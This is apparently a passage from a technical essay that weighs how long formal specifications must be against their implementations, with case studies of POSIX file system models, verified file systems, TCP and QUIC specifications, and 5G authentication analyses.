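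Versioned interfaces have a similar drawback. Early versions of Excel for the Macintosh counted days from January 1, 1904, which avoided the false leap day. Excel then had to support both systems, whose numbers for the same date differ by 1,462. A user who copies dates between workbooks with different systems can get dates that are wrong by four years and a day. A complete specification has to cover both versions, and usually the conversion between them, so its minimum length can't fall until the old version is no longer in use.

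Retiring a version can take years. Python 3 deliberately broke compatibility with Python 2 in 2008, but the developers supported Python 2 until 2020. A company that controls a service can move faster. Anthropic's *Release notes* pair a new version of its programming interface, dated October 21, 2026, with migration instructions. The *Claude Platform release notes* gave a month's notice that a faster mode of one older model would end on November 30, 2026, after which requests for it would return an error. Such changes are easier when callers have accounts and mostly maintain their programs, as Anthropic's do, than on the web, where many old pages have no one left to fix them.

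Keeping a quirk makes more work for a system's maintainers and for everyone who later implements or reviews the specification, while dropping it makes work for the clients. Microsoft gave the work for users as a reason for leaving Excel's date error alone. Correcting it would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day, and users would have to spend considerable time and effort repairing them. Leaving it in makes the day of the week wrong for two months of 1900 and adds a little work for every programmer who writes code to read Excel's files.

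AI may shift this balance by making clients easier to update. If an agent can find and rewrite every program that relies on a quirk, dropping the quirk becomes more attractive. But the owners still have to check the rewritten clients, and in Anthropic's migration the checking took far longer than the writing. An agent also can't update programs it has no access to, and these may be most of the programs that use a file system or network protocol. For example, according to Bishop and colleagues, the machines already using TCP make it almost impossible to change many aspects of its visible behavior.

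Designers of new systems can avoid some of these requirements by limiting what clients can rely on. If a parser has rejected malformed input since its first release, no users depend on it to recover from such input. Randomizing an arbitrary choice, as Go does with the iteration order of maps, also helps, but clients can still come to rely on the randomness. *Software Engineering at Google* (2020), by Titus Winters, Tom Manshreck and Wright, mentions programs that use the random iteration order of a hash table as a source of random numbers and would break if the order became predictable.

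## POSIX file systems

A file system stores data under names and keeps it when the power goes off. On Unix-like machines, programs use it through POSIX, a standard that defines calls such as `open`, `write` and `rename`. Many programs depend on these calls, so file systems are a natural place to look for a specification that has to be long. Several teams have also published the sizes of their formal file system specifications.

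### Why the details multiply

Most calls take a *path*, such as `/home/ana/notes.txt`, and the system must find the file that the path refers to. It looks up each name in turn, starting from the root directory. A name may belong to a *symbolic link*, a small file that contains another path, which the system usually follows. If the link is the last name, the call and its options determine whether the system follows it. The lookup fails if the user lacks permission to search a directory along the way. A failed call returns an error code, and programs may react differently to different codes.

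A slash at the end of a path makes this more complicated. It suggests a directory, so `/tmp/f.txt/` ought to fail if `f.txt` is an ordinary file, but Ridge and colleagues found that Linux sometimes accepts such a path. Suppose instead that `s1` is a symbolic link to a directory and `s2` is a symbolic link to `s1`. One might expect an error when a program tries to read the path stored in the link `s2/`, because the slash should lead to the directory, which is not a link. OS X instead returns the path stored in `s1`.

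Ridge and colleagues classify paths by whether they end in a slash, how many slashes they begin with (zero, one, two or more), and what they lead to (a file, a directory, a symbolic link, nothing or an error). These three properties alone combine to give 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 kinds of path. Since `rename` takes two paths, there are 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs, although some are impossible. The team's generator produced 2,500 test scripts for `rename`, while the standard POSIX test suite has around 50 tests for it.

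SibylFS, the model by Ridge and colleagues, avoids needing a line for each pair of paths by resolving each path before applying the rules for the call. A path resolves to a directory, a file, a name that doesn't exist yet, or an error, so the rules for `rename`, which takes two paths, start from 16 pairs of results. All the calls share a single 291-line module for the rules about slashes and links.

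### The size and scope of SibylFS

SibylFS covers 21 calls that work on files, directories and links, along with permissions, users, groups and working directories. It has 5,981 lines, not counting comments.

| Part of the model | Lines |
|---|---|
| File-system commands | 1,388 |
| Processes and the POSIX interface | 818 |
| Directory and file contents | 502 |
| Path resolution | 291 |
| Type definitions | 888 |
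| Permissions | 208 |
| General-purpose definitions | 286 |
| Formal properties | 1,103 |
| Support files | 497 |

Without the support files and the formal properties, which are about the model itself, 4,381 lines remain. For an earlier version of the model, the team proved that a call that returns an error leaves the file system unchanged. POSIX also requires this, and the rule takes one sentence to state, but FreeBSD violates it. With a certain combination of options, if a program tries to create something under the name of an existing symbolic link to a directory, FreeBSD reports an error but still replaces the link with a new file.

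The 4,381 lines describe four variants of the interface: POSIX itself, Linux, OS X and FreeBSD. When the team first compared OS X with the POSIX variant, about 5,000 recorded test runs failed for `open` alone. Analyzing the failures by hand took four to six weeks. With the finished OS X variant, only 34 of the 21,070 tests failed on OS X's standard file system. On Linux's standard file systems, 9 failed, mostly because of how the team ran the tests.

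So a small number of rules accounted for thousands of differences, whereas the insurer's arbitrary decision table would have needed a separate entry for each. The differences are also concentrated in a few areas. Most of the more than 40 configurations the team tested behaved very similarly when a single process made successful calls without symbolic links, trailing slashes or permissions. Programs that use only this common core depend on much less behavior than SibylFS describes.

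The model also omits crashes, free space, physical disk errors, signals and asynchronous input and output, in which a program continues while the disk works. It leaves out most cases of running out of resources, such as a directory with too many entries. It includes the times at which files change, but the team hardly tested them because checking took too long. A complete specification of the interface would therefore be longer, although a specification of one variant instead of four would be shorter.

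### Code of matching scope

*Finding Bugs in File Systems with an Extensible Fuzzing Framework* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2020) lists ext4 at 50,000 lines and Btrfs, another Linux file system, at 130,000. SibylFS is less than a tenth as long as ext4, but much of ext4 is for storing data quickly and surviving crashes, which SibylFS does not describe. In turn, ext4's 50,000 lines exclude some of what SibylFS covers, because Linux resolves paths and checks most permissions in code that all its file systems share.

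Small file systems make a better comparison. The one in xv6, the teaching system, has about 3,000 lines of C. Liu and colleagues had language models generate SpecFS, a file system with the same design as the verified file system AtomFS. SpecFS has about 4,300 lines of C and would rank 42nd in length among the 82 file systems in a recent version of Linux. SibylFS is about as long as SpecFS and longer than xv6's file system. However, xv6 has no permissions or symbolic links, and neither file system has to cover four variants of the interface, as SibylFS does.

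Ridge and colleagues turned earlier versions of their model into working prototype file systems, which is more direct evidence that a program with SibylFS's scope need not be much longer than SibylFS. The model computes all the states that may follow a call, and the prototype picks one of them. A clean implementation that covers the same calls and keeps its files in memory therefore needs little more than the text of the model, so reading the specification instead of the code saves almost nothing. Any large saving has to come from leaving out the code that manages the disk.

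### What a crash specification adds

Renaming a file can change two directories on the disk. If the power fails between the two writes, the file might end up in both directories or in neither. Many file systems prevent this with a *log*. They write the planned changes to a separate area, mark them as complete, and then copy them to their final places. After a crash, a recovery program carries out the changes marked complete and discards the rest. The disk may finish writes in a different order from the one requested, so the file system has to wait for some writes to finish before it starts others.

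A specification can leave all of this out. FSCQ, built at MIT in 2015, was the first file system with a machine-checked proof that also covers crashes. Its specifications have a condition for before an operation, one for after it, and one for a crash in between. The specification for overwriting part of a file within a transaction amounts to this:

```
before:  the file already has bytes at these positions
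after:   the new bytes are there, and nothing else has changed
crash:   the disk still holds the state from before the transaction
```

In FSCQ's notation, the three conditions take four lines, five lines and one line. Each FSCQ call is a single transaction, so after a crash and recovery it has either happened completely or not at all. FSCQ's developers constructed 320 different disk states that a crash during one series of calls could have left. After recovery, these showed only 10 different sets of files and contents.

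FSCQ is slow because it waits for the disk on every call. Its successor DFSCQ (2017) keeps changes in memory for a while, as ext4 does, so a crash can undo calls that had already succeeded. Its specification therefore describes a sequence of directory trees, one for each recent change. If a program creates directories a, b and c in that order and the system then crashes, the disk will have either none of them, only a, a and b, or all three. Once the program forces its changes to disk, only the latest tree remains. File contents need separate rules, because DFSCQ can write them directly to their final place before the related directory changes are on disk.

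DFSCQ's developers made mistakes in this specification. At first they forgot to require any relationship between the data `read` returns and the file's contents. They noticed only when they used the specification to prove a small application correct. The specification also allowed `mknod`, a call that creates a file, to delete an existing file of the same name. The implementation did this, and the developers found out because it also failed to free the old file's disk space, which made a proof fail. To catch these mistakes by reading the specification, someone would have had to notice a missing requirement, which is harder than noticing a wrong one.

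### Sizes of verified file systems

*Push-Button Verification of File Systems via Crash Refinement* (Sigurbjarnarson, Bornholt and colleagues, 2016) presents Yggdrasil, a toolkit that uses an automatic solver in place of handwritten proofs. Yggdrasil requires *crash refinement*, which means that the specification must allow every disk state the program can produce, including those after crashes and recovery. The main example is Yxv6, a file system similar to xv6's. BilbyFs, another verified file system, runs on raw flash memory. Its figures below come from the lecture slides *Push-button verification of Files Systems via Crash Refinement*.

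| File system | Interface | Size in lines |
|---|---|---|
| FSCQ | Basic POSIX calls, without hard links or concurrency | 31,397 for specification, code, proof and tools together |
| DFSCQ | Basic POSIX calls with delayed writes, without permissions or concurrency | 83,927 for the same things together |
| Yxv6 | Files, directories and symbolic links, without concurrency | 250 of specification, 1,500 of code, 5 of invariants |
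| BilbyFs | Files on raw flash memory | 1,350 of code, 13,000 of proof |

The totals for FSCQ and DFSCQ mainly measure proof effort. BilbyFs has nearly ten lines of proof per line of code, and *SquirrelFS* (2024) gives a general range of 7 to 13 for verified file systems. FSCQ's module for the top-level calls has 1,312 lines, but these include code and proof as well as specifications, which use definitions from lower layers.

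Yxv6 allows the clearest comparison because its specification and code are both in Python and its developers counted them separately. The specification is one sixth as long as the code. It is one twelfth as long as the 3,000 lines of C in xv6's file system, but a factor of two in that ratio comes from the choice of language.

Yxv6's specification is short partly because it does not cover error codes. Its developers also left the search for free disk space unverified and proved only a check on its result, so the system may report a failure when there is still room. FSCQ's specification also does not always determine which error code a call returns, and it allows a call to report that the disk is full when it is not. FSCQ's developers say that specifying the codes would make both the specification and the proofs more complex. SibylFS has to describe many error codes.

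*Flashix* (Reif, Pfähler and colleagues, 2015) describes a verified file system for flash memory with about ten layers of refinement. The top specification has 16 operations, and its state consists of a directory tree, a table of file contents and a table of open files. Flash memory cannot overwrite data in place and wears out, so the intermediate layers keep indexes, collect garbage and spread the wear. A reader who trusts the proofs can skip these layers, but not the bottom one, which contains all the assumptions about the hardware and its driver, because the proofs do not apply if the hardware behaves differently. The text to review is therefore longer than the top specification.

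### Bugs in verified file systems

Kim and colleagues built Hydra, a *fuzzer* (a program that tests software on many generated inputs). It found 157 new bugs in Linux file systems, including three in FSCQ and Yxv6. All three could lose or damage data in a crash, which the file systems' proofs should have ruled out. Hydra also found a fourth problem, in FSCQ, that another testing tool had already reported, and the causes of these problems differ.

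In one case, a program created a directory in FSCQ and asked the system to store it safely, but the directory was gone after a crash. FSCQ can write data through the log or directly to its final location, and a developer said that the proofs did not cover mixing the two. The developers then turned off logged writes in the affected procedure.

The problem that another tool had already reported involved `fdatasync`, which is meant to put a file's data safely on disk. A program wrote 4,000 bytes and called `fdatasync`, but the file was empty after a crash. FSCQ's specification allows this because it requires only that the file contain either all of the data or none. The Linux manual can be read as requiring more. This is a disagreement about the specification, which a careful reviewer of the text could have raised.

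The two Yxv6 bugs were of another kind. In one, a program renamed an empty directory to the name of a directory that contained files. POSIX forbids this, but Yxv6 allowed it, and the files were lost. In the other, a program enlarged a file from 1,947 to 2,791 bytes and asked for it to be stored safely, but after a crash the file had its old size. Yxv6's developers confirmed both bugs and traced them to unverified code that connects the file system to Linux. That code has about 250 lines, as many as the specification, so a reviewer who wanted to rely on Yxv6 would have had to read twice as much text.

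The same thing happened more recently with the compression program lean-zip. According to a post on kirancodes.me, a 156-byte archive with a listed data size of several exabytes could crash it. The proofs cover compression and decompression, but the fault was in the unverified code that reads the archive's structure.

### A file system generated from structured English

Liu and colleagues, whose study of ext4 changes is discussed above, hope to replace such maintenance with changes to a specification. They use their framework, SysSpec, to describe SpecFS in 45 modules. Each module's specification gives the conditions before and after each operation, the functions it needs from other modules, and locking rules that stop concurrent operations from interfering with each other. The specifications are in structured English, with some conditions taken from the formal specification of AtomFS.

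Of the four language models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 generated all 45 modules correctly, judging by tests and manual comparison with reference code. When Gemini instead received an ordinary description and the code of the neighboring modules, it got 81.8 percent right. SpecFS fails 64 of 754 tests in a standard suite, all because of features it lacks. A language model compares the code with the specification and tests check the result, but there is no proof that the code meets the specification. SpecFS keeps its files in memory, and neither the specification nor the code deals with crashes.

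In every layer of SpecFS, the specification has fewer lines than the generated C. The same is true of ten features that the team later added, modeled mostly on ext4. These counts seem to be strong evidence against a high length floor, but a worked example in the paper suggests the opposite. A function that creates a file or directory takes ten lines of C, while its specification takes nearly 40, even in the simplified form the paper prints. Much of the specification describes what other modules provide, and a count for a whole layer may include those descriptions only once. Without them, about 18 lines remain, still more than the C code. The function is an extreme case, since it does little except call other functions.

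The specifications also contain details that users have no reason to read. For a function that looks up a name in a directory, the specification gives the model steps for choosing a section of a hash table, going through its entries, and comparing the hash, parent directory, length and characters of each name. These steps closely match the lines of the C code. This is a detailed design, and a specification of the behavior could leave most of it out.

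The language models needed some of this detail. When DeepSeek received only the conditions before and after each operation, it generated 12 of the 40 simpler modules correctly and none of the five that need locking. When it also received descriptions of the interfaces between modules, it generated all 40 simpler ones correctly. A stronger model might need less text. But English conditions without a proof can also be short because the model fills the gaps sensibly, and a reviewer of verified code cannot assume a sensible reading of whatever the specification leaves out. The line counts for SpecFS therefore do not show how long an adequate specification would be.

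### Verified systems software written by AI

By late 2026, apparently nobody had published a complete file system that an AI system both wrote and proved correct, though AI systems had done comparable work in neighboring areas. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote and verified security software that runs without an operating system, including cryptography and the TLS 1.3 protocol. In *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues tested language models on 849 proof tasks from eight existing verified systems in Rust. The AI-written proofs about xv6 described earlier are closer to the subject, but their main theorem is about what a typed command may print. Yggdrasil had already removed most of the manual proof work for a small file system in 2016, so the remaining question is how much a person has to read.

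### What ratio the cases support

Yxv6 is evidence for a ratio of about one line of specification to six lines of code for a simple file system with loose rules about errors. The SibylFS prototypes suggest a ratio close to one to one for the full interface of a file system that keeps its files in memory. A real file system needs both the full interface and safe storage.

Together, SibylFS's 4,381 lines and Yxv6's 250 make a specification of about 4,600 lines. A clean implementation might need the 4,381 lines again, plus Yxv6's 1,500 for the disk, or about 5,900 in all. By this rough estimate, the specification would be nearly 80 percent as long as the code. The estimate mixes two languages, counts some parts twice and includes four variants of the interface, so the true ratio could easily be half or twice as large.

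The estimate also assumes that users will accept a simple way of storing data. If they need the speed of ext4, the code has to contain many more methods, as the number field sieve does in the factoring example. The specification must then also describe delayed writes, as DFSCQ shows. A specification of 5,000 lines would be a tenth as long as ext4, but some of ext4's features, such as encryption, add required behavior, so one tenth is probably too low.

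The claim that no adequate specification can be much shorter than a clean implementation is plausible for the part of a file system that handles paths, permissions and errors. It is wrong for the part that keeps data safe on a disk, where a one-line requirement about crashes can take a log and a recovery program to implement. A team could shorten the specification of the first part by supporting only one operating system, or by rejecting every path that ends in a slash and leads to an ordinary file. But programs that rely on the existing behavior might then stop working.

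## Network protocols: TCP, QUIC and 5G authentication

A file system's specification can leave out the log, because no other program reads it. A network protocol's specification can leave out less, because the machines that communicate often run software from different makers. When a message is lost, one machine has to detect the loss and the other has to resend the message. Each machine depends on the other's acknowledgments and message formats, so these are part of the required behavior. An implementation therefore has two interfaces to specify, one for the programs on its own machine and one for the machines it communicates with.

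### A specification of TCP as it is

TCP sends a stream of bytes in segments. The receiver acknowledges the bytes that arrive, and the sender resends any that go unacknowledged. The sender also limits its speed to avoid overwhelming the receiver (*flow control*) or the network in between (*congestion control*). Programs use TCP through the *Sockets interface*, a set of calls such as `connect`, `send` and `recv`.

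The 1981 TCP standard has 85 pages of English, and many later documents extend it. None of them describes the Sockets interface in detail. The specification by Bishop and colleagues covers both the protocol and the Sockets interface in formal logic and fills 386 typeset pages. About 125 of these define data types and auxiliary functions, 160 give the rules for Sockets calls, and 75 give the rules for the protocol itself. Two thirds of its 25,800 source lines are comments, which leaves about 8,600 lines of logic. The TCP code in BSD Unix, which programmers often treat as the reference, has 15,000 to 20,000 lines of C. By this count the specification is roughly half as long as the code.

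The two texts differ in scope, however. The specification describes three systems (FreeBSD, Linux and Windows XP) and marks more than 260 places where they behave differently. It also covers UDP, a simpler protocol that sends single messages without guaranteeing delivery. It defines the response to any sequence of calls and any incoming segment, including segments from an attacker. But it leaves out most of IP, the layer that carries segments between machines, as well as the details of C pointers and some TCP extensions. The BSD code has to handle pointers and the rest of the operating system, and it contains shortcuts for common cases that a clean implementation would not need.

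A clean implementation would probably be much closer in length to the specification than the BSD code is. Li and Zdancewic wrote a TCP server in Haskell that closely follows the specification, and it ran three to eight times slower than Linux's. As with the SibylFS prototypes, a working program could reuse much of the specification's structure, but it still needed a strategy wherever the specification allows a choice.

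Bishop and colleagues write that the size of their document "seems to be inescapable". They doubt that TCP has a simple "Platonic essence" to extract, because its mechanisms affect one another and have little modular structure. The rule for receiving an ordinary segment, for example, takes over 1,000 lines of logic, according to *A rigorous approach to networking* by Ridge, Norrish and Sewell. A single segment can carry new data, acknowledge old data, change how much the other side may send, and begin to close the connection, so the rule has to cover all the combinations.

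Shorter descriptions of TCP exist, but they leave out required behavior. Textbooks draw TCP as a diagram of states such as "listening" and "established", with arrows for the segments that lead from one to the next. Bishop and colleagues derived the same kind of diagram from their specification and got many more arrows. They also found that the diagram omits things that matter as much as the named state, such as whether the machine is currently resending data.

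"Inescapable" is too strong for a single new implementation, since its specification need not describe the full range of behavior of three existing systems. Bishop and colleagues would have liked to move congestion control into a replaceable part, leaving only what correct delivery requires in the main text. Some protocols are also much smaller. Other researchers had earlier modeled RIP, which machines use to find routes through a network, and by a simple line count that model is about one fiftieth as long as the TCP specification. The English standard for RIP was precise enough to support a proof with little added.

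The project took about 11 person-years, much of it spent on developing tools and ways of writing the rules. It revealed 33 problems in the three implementations, most of which look like errors. In one, which the team calls pathological, BSD let a program make any socket (one end of a connection) wait for new connections. The specification accepted 92 percent of several thousand recorded test runs, so it matched the systems' behavior closely but not completely.

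The specification has also stayed mostly valid as FreeBSD changed. The original tests used a FreeBSD version from 2002. According to the University of Cambridge's *Network Semantics*, team member Hannes Mehnert updated the specification between 2015 and 2019. FreeBSD had meanwhile changed how much data it sends at the start of a connection and how it adjusts its speed. After small changes, the specification accepted all 115 tests from FreeBSD's own collection that use only features it covers. People who review a specification like this once can expect most of it to stay valid for years.

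### What applications see of TCP

People who write web browsers don't care about segments. The same group wrote a *service-level* specification for them, which describes only what programs at the two ends observe. Its central idea is very short. A connection is a pair of streams, one in each direction, and a stream is a list of bytes with a few flags for opening and closing. Sending appends bytes to the end, and receiving takes them from the front.

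An *abstraction function* connects the two specifications by computing the stream from the state of both machines. Suppose a program has sent `abcdefgh`, and the program at the other end has read only `a`. The receiving machine holds `bcde`, which has arrived but which the program has not read. The sending machine has seen acknowledgments up to `c`, so it still holds `defgh` in case it has to send these bytes again. Both machines hold `de`. The function removes these two bytes from the sender's copy and joins the rest to the receiver's:

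`bcde + fgh = bcdefgh`

The service-level specification of TCP describes the stream that the receiving program has yet to read. Resending a segment doesn't change this stream, so the specification can leave out resending. It needs two values, whereas the protocol-level specification records 44 for each end of a connection, including timers and sequence numbers.

The specification as a whole is hardly shorter at the service level, because it must still describe the Sockets interface. The version published in *TCP, UDP, and Sockets* (Ridge, Norrish and Sewell, 2009) has 305 pages, and its source has around 30,000 lines with comments, about the same as the round figure given for the protocol-level source. Of the 194 rules in the protocol-level specification, 148 are about Sockets calls, with five to ten rules for each interesting call. A call to `send` may finish at once, wait for space, or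 fail because the connection has closed, and the result also depends on options the program has set. All of this is visible to programs, so the rules carry over to the service level almost unchanged.

As in file systems, most of the detail is in the calls that programs use. A designer starting over might give the same two streams far fewer calls. For existing programs, the 148 rules describe what they may rely on more accurately than the picture of two lists of bytes does.

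Neither specification comes with a proof. The team tested the abstraction function by applying it to recorded runs and checking each step against the service-level rules. A proof that the protocol provides the service would let application programmers skip the protocol rules. In 2018 Bishop and colleagues called the scale of such a proof intimidating. AI systems that write proofs make this one more practical, but they do not shorten the Sockets rules.

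### A monitor for QUIC

QUIC is a newer protocol that does the work of TCP and adds encryption. Google began developing it around 2013, and it became an Internet standard in 2021. HTTP/3, the current version of the web's transfer protocol, runs on it. A QUIC connection can carry many independent streams. Each packet contains one or more *frames*, and a STREAM frame carries a piece of one stream.

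McMillan and Zuck (2019), in *Formal specification and testing of QUIC*, specified the protocol in a language called Ivy, using a draft of the standard. Their specification is a *monitor*, a test oracle that checks each packet as it goes by. It keeps a record of what has happened so far. For every kind of event it has a list of requirements, followed by an update to the record. One requirement is that no sender uses the same packet number twice:

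```
before packet_event:
  require not seq_used(source, number)
  seq_used(source, number) := true
```

The rule for STREAM frames is longer but works in the same way. In simplified form, when A sends B a frame with some bytes of a stream, the monitor requires that

- A and B have a connection, and A has the keys for it
- the frame ends no later than the last byte A's application has written
- the bytes in the frame equal the application's bytes at that position
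- the frame has its "end of stream" mark exactly if the application has closed the stream and the frame reaches the end
- the frame stays within the limit that B has set for the stream
- B allows A to use this stream.

Suppose A's application has written 1,000 bytes and B's limit is 800. A frame with 150 bytes starting at position 600 is legal, because it ends at 750. A frame with 250 bytes starting there would break the limit, because it would end at 850. A may resend the legal frame later, or send the bytes that follow it before sending the frame itself. The rule doesn't determine the size, order or timing of the frames. An implementation needs a policy for each, but the specification can leave these policies out, just as a memory allocator's specification can leave out its policies.

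Checking the requirement about the bytes in the frame revealed a serious fault. One server sent frames that were longer than intended, and the extra bytes came from whatever was next in its memory. McMillan and Zuck noticed the fault when the text of a web page turned into binary data, but the monitor had already flagged the frame because its bytes did not match those sent earlier for the same position. The fault appeared about once in 20,000 events, or 40 minutes of testing. It resembles Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in OpenSSL that exposed passwords and keys.

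Ivy can also generate random legal packets from the rules, so the same text can test both servers and clients. These tests also check the specification itself. A rule that is too strict makes the monitor reject packets from working implementations, and one that is too weak lets the generator send packets that real servers refuse. *Compositional Testing of Internet Protocols* (McMillan and Zuck) contrasts this with only monitoring recorded traffic, which exposes only rules that are too strict. A reviewer worried about missing requirements would therefore learn most from the generated packets.

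McMillan and Zuck tested four implementations, which they chose because they had done well in earlier tests against one another. They dropped one early but still found 27 errors in the servers: 12 crashes, 13 violations of the specification, and two cases where a server stopped making progress. They knew the cause of 23 errors, and 18 of these appeared only under unusual conditions, such as messages in an unexpected order. Four errors came at least partly from ambiguities or contradictions in the English standard.

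### What the QUIC specification leaves out

The published rule for STREAM frames takes 14 lines. At that length, rules for all 20 QUIC frame types would take only 280 lines, although the full rules include bookkeeping that the published version omits, and packets need rules too. This estimate is far below the thousands of lines for TCP, even though McMillan and Zuck consider QUIC ten times as complex. Much of the difference arises because their specification covers less. It has no counterpart to the Sockets interface beyond a few simple events, and they ran an existing TLS implementation instead of specifying the cryptographic handshake.

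It also covers only *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens. It omits *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens, for example that the sender repeats lost data until it arrives. The monitor allows a server to repeat data but never requires it, so a server that sent nothing would satisfy every rule. Congestion control is missing because the tester did not run in real time, and error handling is missing because the generator produced only legal packets.

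One of the worst problems was in this gap. A QUIC client may move to another network address, for instance when a phone leaves a Wi-Fi network. The server must check that the client controls the new address before continuing. One server waited for a timer before making this check and restarted the timer at each change of address, so it stopped responding when the tester switched quickly between two addresses. An attacker could cause the same failure by copying packets and sending the copies from another address so that they arrived before the originals. No packet broke a rule, but McMillan and Zuck found the fault because they also recorded how much data got through. Protections against the attack were then added to the standard.

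Much of the standard could not go into the monitor. McMillan and Zuck estimate that a large portion of its statements, perhaps most, can't be usefully tested from outside. For example, the standard requires a client to switch to the server's identifier for the connection after receiving the server's first packet. An observer on the network can't see when the client processes that packet, so the monitor requires the new identifier only if the client's own packet proves that the client has processed the server's packet, for instance by acknowledging it. The standard also requires the client's first choice of identifier to be unpredictable, which no finite number of observations can establish.

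Saif and Matrawy (2025), in *Demystifying QUIC from the Specifications*, likewise warn that nobody can work out QUIC's internal state from its traffic. They add that the English standards are hard to learn from. For example, the main one discusses STREAM frames before explaining what frames are.

A proof about the code can refer to such internal events, as it can to TCP's hidden choices, so a team that verified a QUIC implementation could include many of the requirements that the monitor drops. The team's specification would be longer, and it would describe events inside the program as well as packets on the network.

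### Later tests of QUIC

In *Verifying QUIC implementations using Ivy* (2025, first presented in 2021), Crochet, Rousseaux and colleagues updated the Ivy specification from draft 18 of the standard to draft 29. They tested seven servers with 23 kinds of test and seven clients with 14, running each test 100 times. To test error handling, they wrote variants of the specification that each break one rule, and checked whether the implementation returned the right error code. Some implementations handled nearly all of these cases and others almost none. Several detected the error but sent the wrong code or none.

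The percentage of runs that a program passes is a poor measure of the share of requirements it meets. One server, picoquic, passed the basic stream test in only 56 percent of runs, but nearly all the failures came from a single requirement about changes of address.

They also found a sentence with two readings, which says that after a client changes its address, the server should reply to the address of the "highest-numbered" packet of a certain kind. QUIC numbers its packets separately at each stage of encryption, and the sentence does not specify whether to compare numbers across all stages or only within the last. Picoquic failed under the first reading and passed under the second. Crochet and colleagues think a network specialist would easily choose the right reading. An AI system that wrote both the formal rule and the code could use the wrong reading in both, and the proof would still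 succeed. A reviewer can catch this error only by reading the rule and knowing how other implementations behave.

More recent work fills some of the gaps. *Network Simulator-centric Compositional Testing* (2025) extends the method to time-dependent properties by running implementations in a simulated network. *It Takes a Village* (2025) looks back on the QUIC work and reports that random tests derived from the specification exposed many security flaws, although nobody had designed the tests to find them. Each extension adds rules, so the specification grows as it approaches the scope of the standard. The main standard contains more than 250 MUST statements.

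### How a phone and a network authenticate each other

The TCP and QUIC specifications mostly describe permitted messages. Security protocols also have *goals*, such as keeping a key secret, and stating a goal can take far fewer words than specifying the protocol that achieves it. 5G AKA, the authentication protocol of 5G mobile networks, is a good example because researchers have formalized both its goals and the protocol itself.

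It has three main roles. The *subscriber* has a phone with a SIM card. The *home network* is the company that issued the card. The *serving network* runs the antenna the phone is using, which may belong to another company, for example abroad. The SIM card and the home network share a secret key K, and each keeps a counter. In outline, a successful run goes like this:

1. The phone encrypts its identity for the home network and sends it to the serving network, which passes it on together with its own name.
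2. The home network picks a random number R. From K, R and its counter it computes a check code. From K, R and the serving network's name it computes the response it expects from the phone. It also derives a session key.
3. It sends the serving network R, the counter in masked form, the check code, and a hash of the expected response.
4. The serving network forwards all of these except the hash to the phone.
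5. The phone verifies the check code and makes sure that the counter is higher than its own. It then stores the new counter, computes the response and the session key, and sends the response.
6. The serving network compares the response with the hash and forwards it to the home network.
7. The home network compares it with the expected response and releases the session key and the subscriber's identity to the serving network.

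The counter stops an attacker from reusing an old challenge. If the phone's counter is at 56 and a challenge arrives with 57, the phone accepts it and moves its counter to 57, so a copy of the same challenge then fails. Most modern protocols instead use a fresh random number from each side, but early SIM cards could not generate good random numbers.

Counters can get out of sync. Suppose the home network restores an old backup and sends a challenge with counter 40. The phone rejects it and sends back a synchronization failure message containing the phone's own counter, 57, in masked form with a check code. The home network verifies the code and continues from 58. This *re-synchronization*, which users don't want for its own sake, adds a second kind of message, a second check code and another branch to the protocol.

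The real description is much longer because it must also specify message formats, the exact functions for computing codes and keys, and the behavior of the machines inside each network. The main 5G security standard has well over a hundred pages and refers to other standards.

### The goals of 5G authentication

Basin, Dreier and colleagues modeled the protocol in *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (2018), using Tamarin, a tool that proves properties of security protocols for any number of simultaneous sessions. They also collected the goals from the standards and made them precise. Two of the central ones amount to this:

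```
secrecy:    if a phone or a serving network finishes with key k,
            the attacker does not know k

agreement:  if a serving network finishes with key k for subscriber s,
            then the phone of s has computed k for this serving network,
            and no other session has finished with k
```

Each goal also needs a condition about which parties are honest, since no protocol can keep a key secret if the attacker runs the home network. Even with lines added for the home network's view and for privacy, the list fits on a page and doesn't mention counters, check codes or re-synchronization.

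The 5G standard's short list of security requirements was incomplete. It did not explicitly require the phone and the serving network to agree on the session key, although the protocol's purpose is to establish that key. The phone's side of this agreement fails when the phone accepts a challenge. The challenge's check code does not depend on the serving network's name, so an attacker can take a challenge that the home network issued for network B and present it to the phone as network A. The phone accepts it and computes a key for A, which A does not have. The attack does not reveal the key, and the phone and A discover the mismatch when they try to use it, but the standard did not clearly require them to test the key this way. Basin and colleagues proposed either requiring this test or including the serving network's name in the check code.

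They also confirmed a privacy weakness. An attacker who has recorded one challenge for a particular phone can replay it to all phones nearby. The phone it was meant for finds the check code correct but the counter too old, so it reports a synchronization failure. Every other phone reports a wrong check code. The attacker learns whether the phone's owner is nearby, even though the phone encrypts its identity. Someone reading the description step by step would see two sensible error messages, and would notice the fault only by checking them against the goal that outsiders cannot tell one phone from another.

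A page of goals is quick to read but not necessarily easy to review, because the reader has to know which goals should be on it.

### Three parties or four

In 5G, one component of the home network handles requests from serving networks, and another stores the subscribers' keys and creates the challenges. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild modeled these components separately in *Component-Based Formal Analysis of 5G-AKA* (2019), so their model has four parties instead of three.

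Including the extra party exposed an attack. Suppose an attacker with an ordinary subscription starts a session at the same moment as a victim. The first component requests two challenges from the second and receives two replies. The standard did not specify how to match replies with requests, so an operator could follow it and still build a system that mixes them up. The serving network can then link the attacker's session to the victim's identity, which lets the attacker use the network in the victim's name.

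When the home network is modeled as a single party, these two components exchange no messages that could be confused. The same goals that fail in the four-party model can therefore be proved in this one. Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the home network. Adding a requirement that ties each reply to its request makes the four-party version secure against this attack. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild worked with the standards body to have their corrections adopted.

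A reviewer has to read more than the goals, because the meaning of the theorem also depends on the list of parties, the attacker's powers and the properties of each connection between components. These are still much shorter than the full protocol, but the reviewer needs to know how operators build their networks to judge them.

### Which text a reviewer has to read

If an AI system delivers a protocol implementation with proofs at every level, how much a person has to read depends on the guarantee they want.

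| Guarantee | Text to review |
|---|---|
| Bytes arrive complete and in order | The definition of a stream, and the rules for the Sockets calls the application uses |
| A new TCP implementation works with existing machines and programs | The protocol rules and all the Sockets rules, several thousand lines |
| A QUIC server never sends an illegal packet | The rules for packets and frames |
| A QUIC server delivers its data and does not overload the network | Further rules on liveness, timing and congestion |
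| An attacker cannot learn a 5G session key | The secrecy goal, the list of parties, and the assumptions about attackers and connections |
| A phone works with any operator's network | The full description of the protocol |

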